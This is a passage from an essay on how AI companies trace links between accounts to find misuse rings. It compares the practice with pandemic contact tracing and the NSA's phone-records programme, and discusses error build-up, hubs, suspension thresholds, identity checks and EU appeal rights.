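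Writing style also changes over time. In *When Writing Style Drifts*, Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could tell if two German texts had the same author. Their best models scored between 0.78 and 0.89 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, when both texts were of the same type. The score fell by up to 0.21 as the time between the texts grew to ten years. They found no sign that the spread of AI writing tools had made authors harder to tell apart, but the texts came from a fan fiction website, where people may care more about their style than they do in work emails.

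Half of the pairs in this test had the same author, which makes the scores look better than they would in a trace. A score of 0.89 corresponds very roughly to a likelihood ratio of 8. In the example of a ring with 500 accounts among 10 million, such a match would raise the probability that an account belongs to the ring from 0.005% to 0.04%. Writing style is therefore a poor way to search a whole service, but it may still help an investigator choose between two explanations for a small group of accounts that other evidence has already connected.

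### Combining several links

If each link is weak, the obvious remedy is to require more than one. In the example, an account that shares both the network and the card of the seed seems almost certain to be in the ring:

1/20,000 × 100 × 50,000 = 250, which is a probability of 99.6%

This calculation is correct only if the two links are independent, meaning that unrelated accounts that share a card are no more likely than other unrelated accounts to share a network. In practice they usually are more likely, because people who share a card, such as couples or colleagues on one company's bill, often share a home or workplace too.

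Suppose the 200 unrelated accounts on the card belong to employees of one company, and a dishonest colleague has also charged the ring's accounts to the company. Because the employees work in the same office, 150 of them use the ring's network, compared with only two if the links were independent. The invented numbers are then as follows.

| Link to the seed | Ring accounts | Unrelated accounts | Probability of being in the ring |
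|---|---|---|---|
| Network only | 500 | 100,000 | 0.5% |
| Card only | 500 | 200 | 71% |
| Both, if independent | 500 | 2 | 99.6% |
| Both, in the shared office | 500 | 150 | 77% |

Among accounts that already share the card, the network link has a likelihood ratio of 1.3 instead of 100, because three-quarters of the innocent employees also have that link. An investigator who multiplied the original ratios would expect to ban two innocent people but would ban 150.

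It is easy to count the same evidence twice with other links too. A match in SynchroTrap could require two accounts to use the same IP address within the same hour, so counting the match and the address separately would count the address twice. A proxy reseller's software may give all its accounts the same address, request metadata and rhythm of traffic, but all three are evidence of one fact, that the requests pass through the same reseller.

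The solution is to measure how common each new link is among innocent accounts that already share the earlier ones. In the company example, that is the share of innocent accounts on the card that also use the network. A new link is stronger evidence when it has a different cause from the earlier ones. A distinctive phrase in the prompts would help separate the ring from the other employees, since sharing an office doesn't usually make people send the same unusual request.

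Multiplying the evidence can still be useful when nobody treats the result as a probability. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their indicators aren't independent, so their combined scores are not true probabilities. But of the eight ways they tried to combine the evidence, multiplying everything gave the best average ranking. An AI company could reasonably use such a score to decide which accounts an investigator should look at first, but a score of 99.6% would not justify banning an account without investigating it.

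## How many links outward should a trace go?

A trace should usually go one link beyond the last account that investigators have confirmed with independent evidence. If they keep following links from unchecked accounts, each false link leads to an unrelated person, whose links lead to more unrelated people.

Contact tracers normally trace a patient's contacts, but they trace a contact's own contacts only if that contact tests positive. The NHS app's 6% yield shows why. If the app had also alerted everyone its alerted users had met, without waiting for a test, roughly 6% of 6% of this second group, or about one person in 280, would have caught the virus along the chain.

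Vietnam's health authorities went further in 2020, sending patients' contacts to state quarantine and telling the contacts of those contacts to isolate at home. Acting before a contact tested positive was easier to justify because the contact could already be passing on the virus, and because the country had very few cases. Investigators who trace accounts have less reason to act before checking each account, since membership of a ring doesn't spread along the links while they check.

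### How errors build up

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every account in a ring has five links. Four lead to other ring accounts and one leads to an innocent account, so 80% are correct. Innocent accounts also have five links each, all to other innocent accounts. Every link leads to an account the trace hasn't already reached.

An investigator who starts from one seed account can follow every link, or can check each account and continue only from those that turn out to be in the ring. The table compares these two methods.

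| Hop | Reached by following every link | In the ring | Precision | Reached from confirmed accounts only | In the ring | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 80% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 2 | 25 | 16 | 64% | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| 3 | 125 | 64 | 51% | 80 | 64 | 80% |

Without the checks, precision shrinks by the same factor at every hop:

precision at hop n = 0.8ⁿ

Over three hops, both methods find the same 84 ring accounts. Following every link also reaches 71 innocent accounts, compared with 21 for the careful method. The checks don't reduce recall because innocent accounts never lead back to the ring in this example. Real ones sometimes do, so an investigator who stops at every innocent account will miss a few guilty ones.

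The check must rely on something other than the link, such as what the account's owner asked the model to do. If an investigator treats the link itself as confirmation, every linked account passes and the trace follows every link. The check also has to confirm most of the ring's accounts. If it confirmed only three of every four, precision would stay at 80%, but the trace would find 52 ring accounts instead of 84, because it would not follow links from the unconfirmed accounts.

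The least realistic assumption is that every link leads to a new account. Real rings run out of accounts, so even a careful trace gets less accurate as it nears the end of a ring. Suppose this ring has 40 accounts, counting the seed, and the first two hops go as in the table. The investigator has then found 21 of them, so the third hop can add at most 19 more, while false links keep leading to new accounts outside it. At best, 19 of the 80 new accounts (24%) belong to the ring if the investigator follows every link, and 19 of 35 (54%) do with the checks.

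### The NSA's phone records

The US National Security Agency (NSA) ran the largest documented multi-hop tracing programme, collecting records of most Americans' phone calls to look for terrorists. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. The fullest public account of how it worked is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews US counterterrorism programmes.

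Before analysts could trace from a phone number, one of 22 designated officials had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was associated with a terrorist organisation. The NSA called such a number a seed. The analyst could then see all the numbers in contact with the seed (the first hop), all of those numbers' contacts (the second), and all of their contacts (the third). The software blocked a fourth hop. Analysts didn't need any suspicion about the numbers at the first or second hop to continue the trace from them.

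The board worked out how far this could reach if each number had 75 contacts that the trace hadn't already found:

second hop: 75 × 75 = 5,625 numbers

third hop: 75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 numbers

The NSA used around 300 seeds in 2012. The board estimated that a year's traces at that rate would include over 120 million phone numbers, equivalent to more than a third of the US population. The true figure was probably lower, because friends and colleagues call many of the same people. NSA technicians could also remove "high volume" numbers before analysts searched the records.

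Few of these numbers led to any action. In the first three years of court supervision, from May 2006, the NSA sent other agencies 277 reports containing about 2,900 numbers. Most people whose numbers the NSA reached never knew, whereas an alert from the NHS app told someone to stay at home. The NSA's low precision therefore did less immediate harm than it would in a system that banned everyone it reached.

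Even so, the results were poor. Intelligence agencies gave the board 12 cases in which the programme had contributed to a success. In five of them, it helped by suggesting that a foreign plot had no American connection. The board found only one case in which the programme had arguably identified an unknown terrorism suspect. In that case, the NSA noticed an indirect link between a Somali number it was tracking and a number in San Diego, whose user, Basaaly Moalin, turned out to be sending money to the militant group al-Shabaab. But the FBI had investigated Moalin before, and his number had already come up in other open investigations.

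#### The case for more hops

The NSA defended wide traces by arguing that they can reveal connections a narrow one would miss. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board illustrates this with a suspect, A, who calls an unknown number, B. Nothing about the calls looks odd, so investigators who worked one hop at a time might never ask for B's records. Those records might show that B also calls C, another suspect.

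In a second example, A calls D, E and F. The next hop shows that E and F also call each other, always around the time one of them has spoken to A, while D has no connection to either. Investigators would then concentrate on E and F. This seems the better argument for an AI company, because the company would use the second hop to judge accounts at the first, without having to suspect anyone at the second.

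The board accepted that investigators might lose some insight without automatic access to further hops. But it found no case in which the programme's speed, breadth or five years of stored records had produced a concrete result that investigators couldn't have got otherwise. It recommended ending the programme, with two of its five members dissenting.

In the meantime, the board wanted traces cut from three hops to two, and it wanted analysts to get fresh approval before tracing from any number at the second hop. It reasoned that each hop makes the connection more remote and adds "exponentially greater numbers" of false positives. The board's proposal is close to the careful method in the table, although suspicion is a lower standard than confirmation.

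President Obama had already cut the limit to two hops on 17 January 2014, after the board had briefed him but six days before it published its report. The White House (2014) still defended the programme as "a capability that we must preserve" and pointed out that an earlier review had found no sign of intentional abuse.

#### What happened at two hops

In 2015 Congress replaced the programme with a narrower one under the USA Freedom Act. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order to obtain those within two hops of a target. The NSA still collected about 151 million records in 2016 from orders covering 42 targets, according to Just Security, a law and policy website. In 2017 it collected more than three times as many, with 40 targets. In 2018 an estimated 11 targets led to about 434 million records, an average of 39 million each, according to the Civil Rights Litigation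 Clearinghouse.

That is far more than ordinary phone use would produce. A two-hop order covered the target's own calls and the calls of everyone the target had been in contact with. If a target had 75 contacts, 39 million records would be more than 500,000 for each phone, or about 1,400 a day for a year. The totals included duplicates, some targets probably had several phones, and the records may have gone back more than a year. But some of the contacts were probably businesses or automated systems that call huge numbers of people. If so, the two-hop limit did little to keep the trace small, because one busy number at the first hop can bring in more strangers than an extra hop through ordinary phones.

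Errors also passed from one hop to the next, much as in the invented example. In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting all the call records it had collected under the new law. The New York Times reported that phone companies had sent the agency some inaccurate records, and that it had used numbers from them to request more, so it had collected the call records of people who had never been in contact with a target. The agency deleted hundreds of millions of records rather than try to separate the good ones from the bad.

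The oversight board returned to the subject in February 2020 and found that the new programme had cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Only two of these gave the FBI information it didn't already have. One led the FBI to vet someone and take no further action, and the other led it to open a foreign intelligence investigation.

The NSA had suspended the programme by then because of its cost, its limited value and the problems with the data. The government still asked Congress to renew the legal authority, arguing that terrorists' habits change and the tool might become useful again. That is a reasonable argument for keeping a power in reserve, but the programme's results give it little support. Congress let the authority lapse in March 2020.

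AI companies can expect a better yield from their own traces, since a flagged account often belongs to a ring, whereas most people who speak to a terrorism suspect aren't terrorists. But the NSA found almost nothing useful in the later hops, even with trained analysts, a formal test for every seed and billions of records.

### Tracing back to the source

A trace can also find more if it goes in a better direction. Most contact tracing during the pandemic went forward, from a patient to the people that patient might have infected. Backward tracing looks first for whoever infected the patient and then for the other people that person infected.

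Tracing backward works well when a few people cause most of the infections. Suppose 100 people have a virus. Ninety infect nobody and the other ten infect ten people each. Tracing forward from a randomly chosen member of the original 100 finds one new case on average. But tracing backward from any of the new cases leads to one of the ten, who infected nine other people as well.

Endo and colleagues put this into a formula in a 2020 modelling study of backward tracing for COVID-19:

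average number infected by the source = 1 + R × (1 + 1/k)

R is the average number of people each case infects, and k describes how evenly infections are spread across cases. When k is smaller, fewer people cause most of the infections. If R is 1 and k is 0.2, the average case infects one person, but the source of a randomly chosen infection has infected seven on average. In a model using values realistic for COVID-19, the source had infected an estimated 3 to 10 times as many people as a randomly chosen case. Adding backward tracing to forward tracing typically prevented two to three times the share of later infections that forward tracing alone prevented. These results depend on tracers finding the source, who may have recovered by then.

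The counterpart for accounts is to look for the operator or reseller who set up the flagged account before looking for other accounts that resemble it. Suppose nine resellers run 100 accounts each and a tenth reseller runs 9,100. If every account is equally likely to be flagged, 91% of flagged accounts will belong to the tenth reseller, so tracing one at random will usually lead to the largest operation, provided investigators can identify who runs the account.

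Finding out who set up an account may not show whose requests it carried, as with the pool that served Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Investigators may not know which way a link runs. Kojaku and colleagues studied this problem in *The effectiveness of backward contact tracing in networks* (2021). People with many contacts are more likely both to catch a virus and to pass it on, so they tend to appear on several patients' contact lists. In simulations, tracers could therefore trace backward without knowing who had infected whom, by concentrating on the people who appeared most often. An AI company could do something similar by tracing from several flagged accounts at once and looking for a payment card, relay server or device that many of them share.

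### Hubs

Anything that keeps coming up in a trace is probably a hub, a point in the graph with a very large number of links. It may be the relay that a reseller uses for thousands of accounts, which would be the best lead in the investigation. It may also be a mobile provider's shared address, which comes up often only because so many people use it.

Mistaking a widely shared address for a link between ring members can ruin a trace. Suppose the seed account has five links, of which four are correct and the fifth is an address shared with 2,000 strangers. Although 80% of the links are correct, only 4 of the 2,004 accounts the trace reaches are in the ring, a precision of 0.2%.

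Some hubs lead mostly to victims. Anthropic describes how a Russian espionage group, suspected to be Midnight Blizzard, broke into at least three companies that run wi-fi for hotels. When guests connected, their traffic, device identifiers and network addresses went to servers the group controlled. An investigator could learn a lot about the attackers from those servers, but following every connection outward from them would mostly lead to hotel guests.

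The simplest precaution is to remove the busiest points before tracing, as the NSA's technicians could. But an AI company that did so might also remove the reseller it was looking for.

A better way is to test the hub before following its links. The investigator randomly picks, say, 50 of its accounts and checks each on its own evidence. If 45 belong to the ring, the operator probably controls the hub. If none do, ring accounts probably make up less than 6% of the hub's accounts, and the investigator should look for a more specific link. Checking 50 accounts is worthwhile if it keeps 2,000 strangers out of the trace, although a sample this small can easily miss a few ring accounts in a large group.

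#### Spreading suspicion thinly

Software can also reduce the weight of a hub automatically. Suppose a seed shares a card with five other accounts and a network address with 1,000. The software gives the seed one unit of suspicion and splits it equally between the card and the address. Each then divides its half among its other accounts:

through the card: 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.1 for each account

through the address: 0.5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0005 for each account

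An account linked through the card gets 200 times as much suspicion as one linked through the address. Malloy and colleagues weighted shared internet addresses on the same principle. If the software traces another hop, it divides these small amounts again, so suspicion decreases with distance and no one has to set a fixed limit on the number of hops.

SybilRank, a system for finding fake accounts on social networks, starts from accounts that staff know to be genuine rather than from flagged ones. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues described it in a 2012 paper. The software gives the genuine accounts an initial amount of trust, and in each round every account splits its trust equally among its friends. After a limited number of rounds, the software divides each account's trust by its number of friends, so that accounts don't score well merely for having many friends. The accounts with the lowest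 scores are the most likely to be fake.

The number of rounds matters for the same reason that the number of hops does. Fake accounts usually have few genuine friends, so trust reaches them slowly. SybilRank stops early because, if it ran for long enough, trust would spread through the whole network in proportion to each account's number of friends, and dividing by that number at the end would give every account the same score.

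The researchers tested SybilRank on Tuenti, a Spanish social network where one of them worked. Judging by the accounts that staff inspected, about 90% of the 200,000 accounts it ranked most suspicious deserved suspension. Only about 5% of the user-reported accounts that staff inspected were fake.

That result may not carry over to an AI service. Most fake accounts on a social network have few links to genuine users, because a genuine user has to accept each friend request. Accounts on an AI service can be linked by a shared network address, which doesn't require anyone's consent. A ring that uses ordinary mobile connections may have as many links to honest customers as those customers have to one another.

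A more basic flaw in reducing the weight of hubs is that a hub's size doesn't show whether its users are innocent. If a reseller ran 20,000 accounts through one relay, each would receive only 0.000025 units of suspicion through it, a twentieth of what each customer behind the 1,000-account address receives. The largest rings would then be the easiest to overlook. Ranking helps decide which ordinary accounts to check first, but a person should still examine the largest hubs separately.

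### When to stop

The oversight board's rule for phone numbers would suit an AI company if the standard of proof were higher. Before continuing from a linked account, an investigator should be able to say what evidence, apart from the link, shows that the account belongs to the ring. Recording that evidence at each hop would also make mistakes easier to undo. If an account later turns out to be innocent, the company can find everything it reached through that account, instead of having to throw away the whole trace as the NSA did.

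Looking one hop further can still be worthwhile if it helps the investigator judge an account the trace has already reached, as with callers E and F. For example, the investigator might find that two linked accounts share a second card, which would strengthen the case against both. The investigator would need separate evidence about other people who have used that card before extending the trace to them.

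A trace should also stop when it reaches a victim, such as the owner of a stolen API key. If the owner is a company, the next hop would lead to its employees and customers. The trace should instead go back towards the thief, for instance through the addresses from which someone used the key after the theft.

Finding fewer new accounts is another reason to stop. Investigators don't know how large a ring is, but they can track how often a confirmed account's links lead back to accounts they already have. In the ring of 40, the third hop has 64 correct links but at most 19 new ring accounts to find, so most of the links would lead to accounts the investigators had already found. That pattern suggests the trace has found most of what its links can reach. It doesn't rule out a second pool of accounts with separate cards and relays, which extra hops wouldn't reach.

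When to stop a trace depends on what else the investigators could be doing. If checking 100 more accounts on an old trace would find two members of a spam ring, and the same work on a fresh seed would find 30, they should move to the fresh seed. If the two accounts might instead belong to people trying to make a dangerous virus, the extra checks could easily be worth doing. Severe misuse can justify checking more accounts, but it doesn't make an account with a weak link more likely to be involved.

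## What should happen to an account the trace reaches?

A company should suspend a linked account only if the account probably belongs to the ring and a milder response, such as an identity check, wouldn't be enough. How sure the company needs to be depends on how much harm it would do by suspending an innocent user or by leaving a ring member's account active.

### How sure is sure enough?

Let p be the probability that an account belongs to the ring. Suspending the account is a mistake if it is innocent, which has a probability of 1 − p. Leaving it alone is a mistake if it belongs to the ring, which has a probability of p. Call the cost of a wrongful suspension C_FP (for "false positive") and the cost of wrongly leaving an account alone C_FN (for "false negative"). Suspension has the lower expected cost when:

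(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

This rearranges to:

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Only 6% of the people the NHS app alerted were infected, so by the same formula, quarantine made sense only if missing an infected contact was at least 16 times as bad as keeping a healthy one at home. That was plausible in 2020 but much less so by the time of the "pingdemic".

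The formula works for milder responses too, if C_FP is the cost of imposing that response on an innocent user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trace reaches a workspace shared by 60 employees of one firm, and investigators think there is a 60% chance that a misuse ring runs it. One unit of cost is five minutes of an honest person's time. Leaving a ring's workspace open does 100 units of harm. An identity check costs an honest firm 1 unit, while suspension costs it 900, which is what 60 people lose if each wastes an hour and a quarter. The thresholds are:

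identity check: 1 ÷ (1 + 100) = about 1%

suspension: 900 ÷ (900 + 100) = 90%

A score of 60% is far above the first threshold and well below the second, so the company should ask for proof of identity and leave the workspace open while it waits.

Suspension is also harder to justify when a less burdensome check is available, because it has to be better than the check, not just better than doing nothing. If the check would prevent 90 of the 100 units of harm from an abusive account, suspension would prevent only 10 more, but it would do 899 more units of harm than the check if the account were innocent. The probability of abuse needed to justify suspension therefore rises to 899 ÷ 909, or about 99%.

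The score also has to match the response. A 60% chance that the ring runs the whole workspace is different from a 60% chance that one employee belongs to the ring. In the second case, the company could suspend only that employee, which would do about 15 units of harm if the suspicion were wrong. The threshold for that suspension would be only 13%, so a 60% chance would be enough to justify it.

An AI company may be tempted to set its thresholds too low, because most of the harm from a wrongful suspension falls on its customers. If it counted only its own lost revenue, say 50 units, the threshold for suspending the firm would drop from 90% to 33%. It might also overestimate the benefit of a suspension. C_FN should include only the harm that a suspension would prevent, and the Alibaba case showed that operators can quickly move to other accounts. If they could replace half of the lost activity,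 the threshold would rise from 90% to 95%.

Extreme harms lower the threshold. If the ring might be trying to make a dangerous virus, C_FN could be 100,000 units, and under the formula the company should suspend the firm even if the chance of its involvement were only 1%. That might occasionally be right, but nobody can estimate such a cost well. The company could also get much of the benefit by blocking requests about dangerous viruses from that workspace while it investigates, a restriction most firms would never notice.

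### Two companies locked out

On 17 April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts belonging to Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm. According to the notice quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, automated systems had detected "a high volume of signals" that violated the usage policy, and staff had reviewed them. The notice didn't say which rule Belo had broken. Employees lost their conversation histories and Claude's connections to their other software. Belo could appeal only through an online form.

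Patricio Molina, a Belo executive, complained on X, and the firm got its accounts back after 15 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). Molina said the suspension was apparently a false positive. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, also calls it one, but gives no evidence beyond the suspension and the restored access. The suspension was probably a mistake, since Anthropic reversed it quickly, but Anthropic might not have acted as quickly if the complaint had attracted less attention.

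If the notice was accurate, human review didn't prevent the error. Reviewers who look only at the signals that triggered an automated system can confirm that those signals exist without learning whether they have an innocent explanation.

The following Monday, alpinisme reported a similar lockout at another company in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a post on the forum Hacker News. The poster, who claimed to work at the agricultural technology firm, said that about 70 users there woke up to emails suspending their accounts. The poster first assumed the ban was personal and tried to remember what might have caused it. Colleagues realised that everyone had lost access only when they compared notes. They wondered whether conversations about fertiliser were to blame.

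This is the firm's side of the story, and the number of people affected is uncertain. gentic.news (2026), an AI-generated summary of a Reddit post that seems to describe the same firm, puts it at about 110. index.vn also gives 110 and says the firm is American. A day and a half after the suspension, Anthropic hadn't replied to the appeal. Neither side appears to have said publicly how the case ended.

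According to the Hacker News post, the firm's separate API account kept working, and Anthropic sent a renewal bill for it. But the administrators couldn't check its usage or billing, because Anthropic had suspended their logins. If the firm had been dangerous, its software could have kept using Claude with less supervision than before.

Neither case is known to have come from tracing links between accounts. An automated system may have misread ordinary requests, or one employee may have broken a rule. But a trace that wrongly reached a company workspace could do the same damage. In the invented example, each employee lost an hour and a quarter to the suspension. Belo's staff lost access for 15 hours, though some of that time was outside working hours.

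Companies can reduce the harm from wrongful suspensions by making suspensions less severe. If a suspended firm could still read and download its old conversations, a wrongful suspension might do it 450 units of harm instead of 900. The threshold would then fall from 90% to 82%, so the company could act on slightly weaker evidence.

### The account OpenAI missed

A company can also make the opposite mistake and miss an account it should have acted on. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account belonging to the person who later carried out a deadly attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. An automated system had flagged the account, and human reviewers had considered telling the police. They decided against it because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", according to a letter to Canada's AI minister from O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy.

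OpenAI has a system for finding people who open new accounts after a ban, but it missed the attacker's second account. The company found that account only after the attacker's name became public, and then told the police about it. In the letter, O'Leary promised to improve the system and prioritize finding the most dangerous offenders.

The letter doesn't say when the attacker opened the second account, what they used it for, or which links the system looked for. Searching for a known name is also much easier than looking for a banned account's owner among hundreds of millions of users. Still, OpenAI found the second account through the name, which suggests that there was a link to find.

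Closing the second account might not have prevented the attack, since closing the first one didn't. A report to the police might have been more likely to, and O'Leary says that OpenAI would refer the first account to them under its current rules. Banning accounts on weaker evidence wouldn't fix this, so a company needs a separate threshold for going to the police, based on the danger to other people and not on how many rules the user has broken. A mistaken report could also harm an innocent user by bringing the police to their door.

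### Daily tests instead of quarantine

During the pandemic, close contacts of a pupil who tested positive at an English school normally had to stay at home. *Quantifying pupil-to-pupil SARS-CoV-2 transmission* (Leng, Hill and colleagues, 2022) reports that this reduced the spread of the virus but could lead to high levels of absence. English schools also tried checking close contacts instead of excluding them.

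In a trial published in the Lancet in 2021, Young and colleagues compared this policy with daily testing. *Study‐design in pandemics* reports that they randomly assigned 201 secondary schools and colleges, 99 to keep isolating contacts at home as before and 102 to offer contacts a rapid test each day instead. The trial ran for ten weeks to 27 June 2021, and 162 of the schools took an active part.

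In the testing that *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses* describes, contacts took a test when they arrived at school each morning. Those who tested negative could go to class but still had to isolate at home after school and at weekends. Five negative tests over seven days ended the restrictions, while a positive test meant ten days of isolation.

The school trial tested whether daily testing controlled the virus about as well as isolation. The researchers set the limit at a 50% relative increase in transmission compared with isolation, and daily testing met this standard. Daily testing could still have been somewhat worse than isolation, since a 20% increase, for example, would have been within the limit. A second British trial of daily testing reached the same conclusion, according to *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented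 in the UK*, a review of the research. The review rated the overall certainty of the evidence as moderate, partly because one modelling study had concluded that testing and releasing contacts couldn't contain outbreaks.

The trial is good evidence that a quick check can replace exclusion when it tests for the problem itself. An identity check on an AI service only partly meets that description, because it can show that an account's owner is a real person but not whether that person belongs to a misuse ring.

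Reviewing what an account does each day is a closer counterpart to daily testing. If each review had a 50% chance of spotting a ring account, five reviews would miss only about 3% of them:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03

That assumes each review has an independent chance of catching the account. An operator whose requests always look harmless might pass all five for the same reason, just as a pupil who swabbed badly every morning might keep testing negative.

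### Checks, limits, reviews and suspensions

ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Without Notice*, a summary of Anthropic's usage policy, says that Anthropic can throttle, suspend or permanently close an account that breaks its rules. Throttling limits how fast or how much someone can use the service. The main responses compare as follows.

| Response | Burden on an innocent user | Main weakness against a ring |
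|---|---|---|
| Closer review | Staff may read private conversations | Misuse continues during the review |
| Rate limit | Work slows down, especially for heavy users | A few harmful requests can still get through |
| Identity check | A few minutes, or the account if the user can't pass | Ring members may have real documents |
| Suspension | Loss of work, tools and records | Operators may already have other accounts |

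Closer review is usually the best first step, because it can produce evidence that doesn't depend on the link and doesn't alert whoever runs the account. But staff can review only so many accounts, and some misuse is too dangerous to allow to continue during a review.

Rate limits suit misuse that depends on volume, such as copying a model's answers. They work less well against an operator like Moonshot, which spread its requests over thousands of accounts. They are also a poor response to someone seeking help with a weapon, who may need only one answer. Among innocent users, a person who asks a chatbot three questions a day may never notice a limit that breaks a developer's app for thousands of customers.

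#### The hidden cost of an identity check

Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, to check users' identities. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the check typically takes under five minutes. Users need a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept scans, digital IDs, student cards or temporary paper documents, so some honest people can't pass, such as someone waiting for a replacement passport.

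The check does much more harm if failing it means losing the account. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a trace reaches 1,000 personal accounts, of which 300 belong to a ring. Ninety per cent of the ring accounts and 10% of the innocent ones fail the check or never complete it.

| | Ring accounts | Innocent accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Fail or don't complete the check | 270 | 70 |
| Pass | 30 | 630 |

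If the company bans everyone who fails the check, it wrongly bans 70 people, compared with 700 without a check. Even so, 21% of the accounts it closes belong to innocent people.

It also means that the check costs an innocent user more than five minutes on average. If a wrongful ban costs a person 100 units and the check itself costs 1, the average cost is:

1 + 10% × 100 = 11 units

Suppose a ring account does 100 units of harm and the check prevents 90% of it. The threshold for demanding a check is then 11 ÷ (11 + 90), or about 11%, compared with 1% in the first example, where honest users always passed. A company could lower the threshold by giving people who fail another way to prove themselves, such as a video call or a letter from their employer.

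Some users say they lost their accounts despite completing the check. In October 2026, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) reported complaints on Reddit, X and Telegram from people who had verified their identity with Russian documents. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). A passport is a poor guide to which country someone is using a service from. But Anthropic hasn't confirmed that nationality was the reason for the bans, and the complaints don't show how many Russian passport holders passed the check and kept their accounts.

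When several accounts need a check, the company should usually send all the requests on the same day, so that the first one doesn't warn the operators.

Suspension makes sense when the evidence is strong and milder responses wouldn't stop the harm. It is often the wrong response to a stolen API key, even if the link is certain, because the company can cancel the key and issue the owner a new one. Coerced workers are a harder case, since leaving their accounts open may also help the people controlling them.

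### Notice and appeal

People can't correct a mistake if they don't know what the company thinks they did. A notice to the owner of a linked account should name the rule and the kind of link, for example "your account shares a payment card with accounts we have banned". An honest customer could then explain that the card belongs to their employer. A fraudster would learn fairly little from the notice, since Anthropic already publishes the kinds of link it uses. The notice shouldn't identify the other accounts, because their owners may also be innocent. If the suspension covers a whole organisation, the notice should state that, which would have made the suspension less confusing for the agricultural firm's employees.

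Anthropic reversed about 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026, according to 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026). Whoever decides an appeal should look for evidence other than the account's link to a flagged one, and shouldn't be the person who approved the suspension.

A successful appeal should also help people who didn't appeal. In the earlier example of a shared office, a trace through the card and the network would have led the AI company to suspend 150 innocent employees. If one in ten appealed and won, 15 would get their accounts back and 135 would stay locked out because of a link the company now knew was misleading. The company should review every account it suspended because of that link, much as the early NHS design recalculated every contact's score when the person who had triggered the alerts tested negative.

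#### What EU law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives some users a right to an explanation and an appeal. How strong these rights are depends on how the law classifies the service.

The text of the Act published by the Council of the EU requires a hosting service, which stores information for its users, to give reasons when it suspends an account because of illegal or rule-breaking content. The service must tell the user what facts it relied on, which law or rule the content broke and why, and how to challenge the decision. If software played a part, the service must disclose that too. The explanation must arrive by the day the suspension begins, but the service doesn't have to warn the user beforehand. Belo's notice probably wouldn't have met this standard, because it cited the usage policy but not the part Belo had broken.

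These duties also apply to some responses short of suspension. In the legal commentary *Fair Moderation Process*, Husovec (2024) lists slowing down a service among the restrictions that require an explanation. Software can write the explanation. The Act exempts deceptive commercial content sent in bulk, such as spam, but Husovec considers this exemption narrow and says it usually wouldn't cover war propaganda. The operators of many of the influence campaigns that OpenAI describes might therefore be entitled to an explanation.

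It's less clear whether a company must explain a suspension based only on a link to another account. The duty to explain covers restrictions based on information the user provided, and a shared network address doesn't fit that description very well. Husovec argues that the Act's broader definition of content moderation should include users' behaviour as well as their content. A court that read the duty to explain the same way would probably side with the suspended user.

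A hosting service that makes its users' information available to the public is an online platform and has further duties. It must let users appeal for free for at least six months after a decision, and it can't leave the appeal entirely to software. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide. The platform pays the fees if it loses, but it doesn't have to accept the outcome. Small companies are mostly exempt from these duties.

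Chatbots don't fit neatly into these categories. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores what users type. They also think its custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that users can build and share, have features of a platform. Legal scholars haven't even agreed on how to classify ordinary search engines.

The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, published on 31 August 2026, names ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", with extra duties that apply by January 2027. These include assessing and reducing risks to the public, but they don't appear to give a suspended user a new right of appeal. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function and that the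 status of the chat function is still undecided.

The classification may also matter in cases like Tumbler Ridge. Hosting services must promptly tell the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, including one that hasn't happened yet but is likely to. The Act doesn't require the threat to be imminent, so its standard seems lower than the one OpenAI applied in June 2025.

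AI companies already report on some of their services under the Act. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function, the GPT catalogue, a developer forum and the Sora 1 video generator. The letter says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" through the appeal process the Act requires of platforms. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says "some aspects" of Claude.ai are covered, without saying which.

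Neither company includes its API. If a trace wrongly reaches a developer's API account, the developer may have to rely on the contract and the company's goodwill, even if thousands of people use the app that stopped working.

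## What does tracing reveal about innocent users?

An investigator may read a user's conversations before clearing the account. The user keeps the account and probably never finds out. More accurate bans wouldn't prevent this harm, because it comes from reading the conversations.

Contact-tracing apps raised the same problem. The NHS app notified roughly 17 people for each one who later tested positive, and it had to process information about all of them. In 2020 the designers of these apps argued over who should hold that information. In a central design, a health authority's server works out who has met whom, while in a decentralised design each phone checks its own contacts.

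### Matching on a server or on a phone

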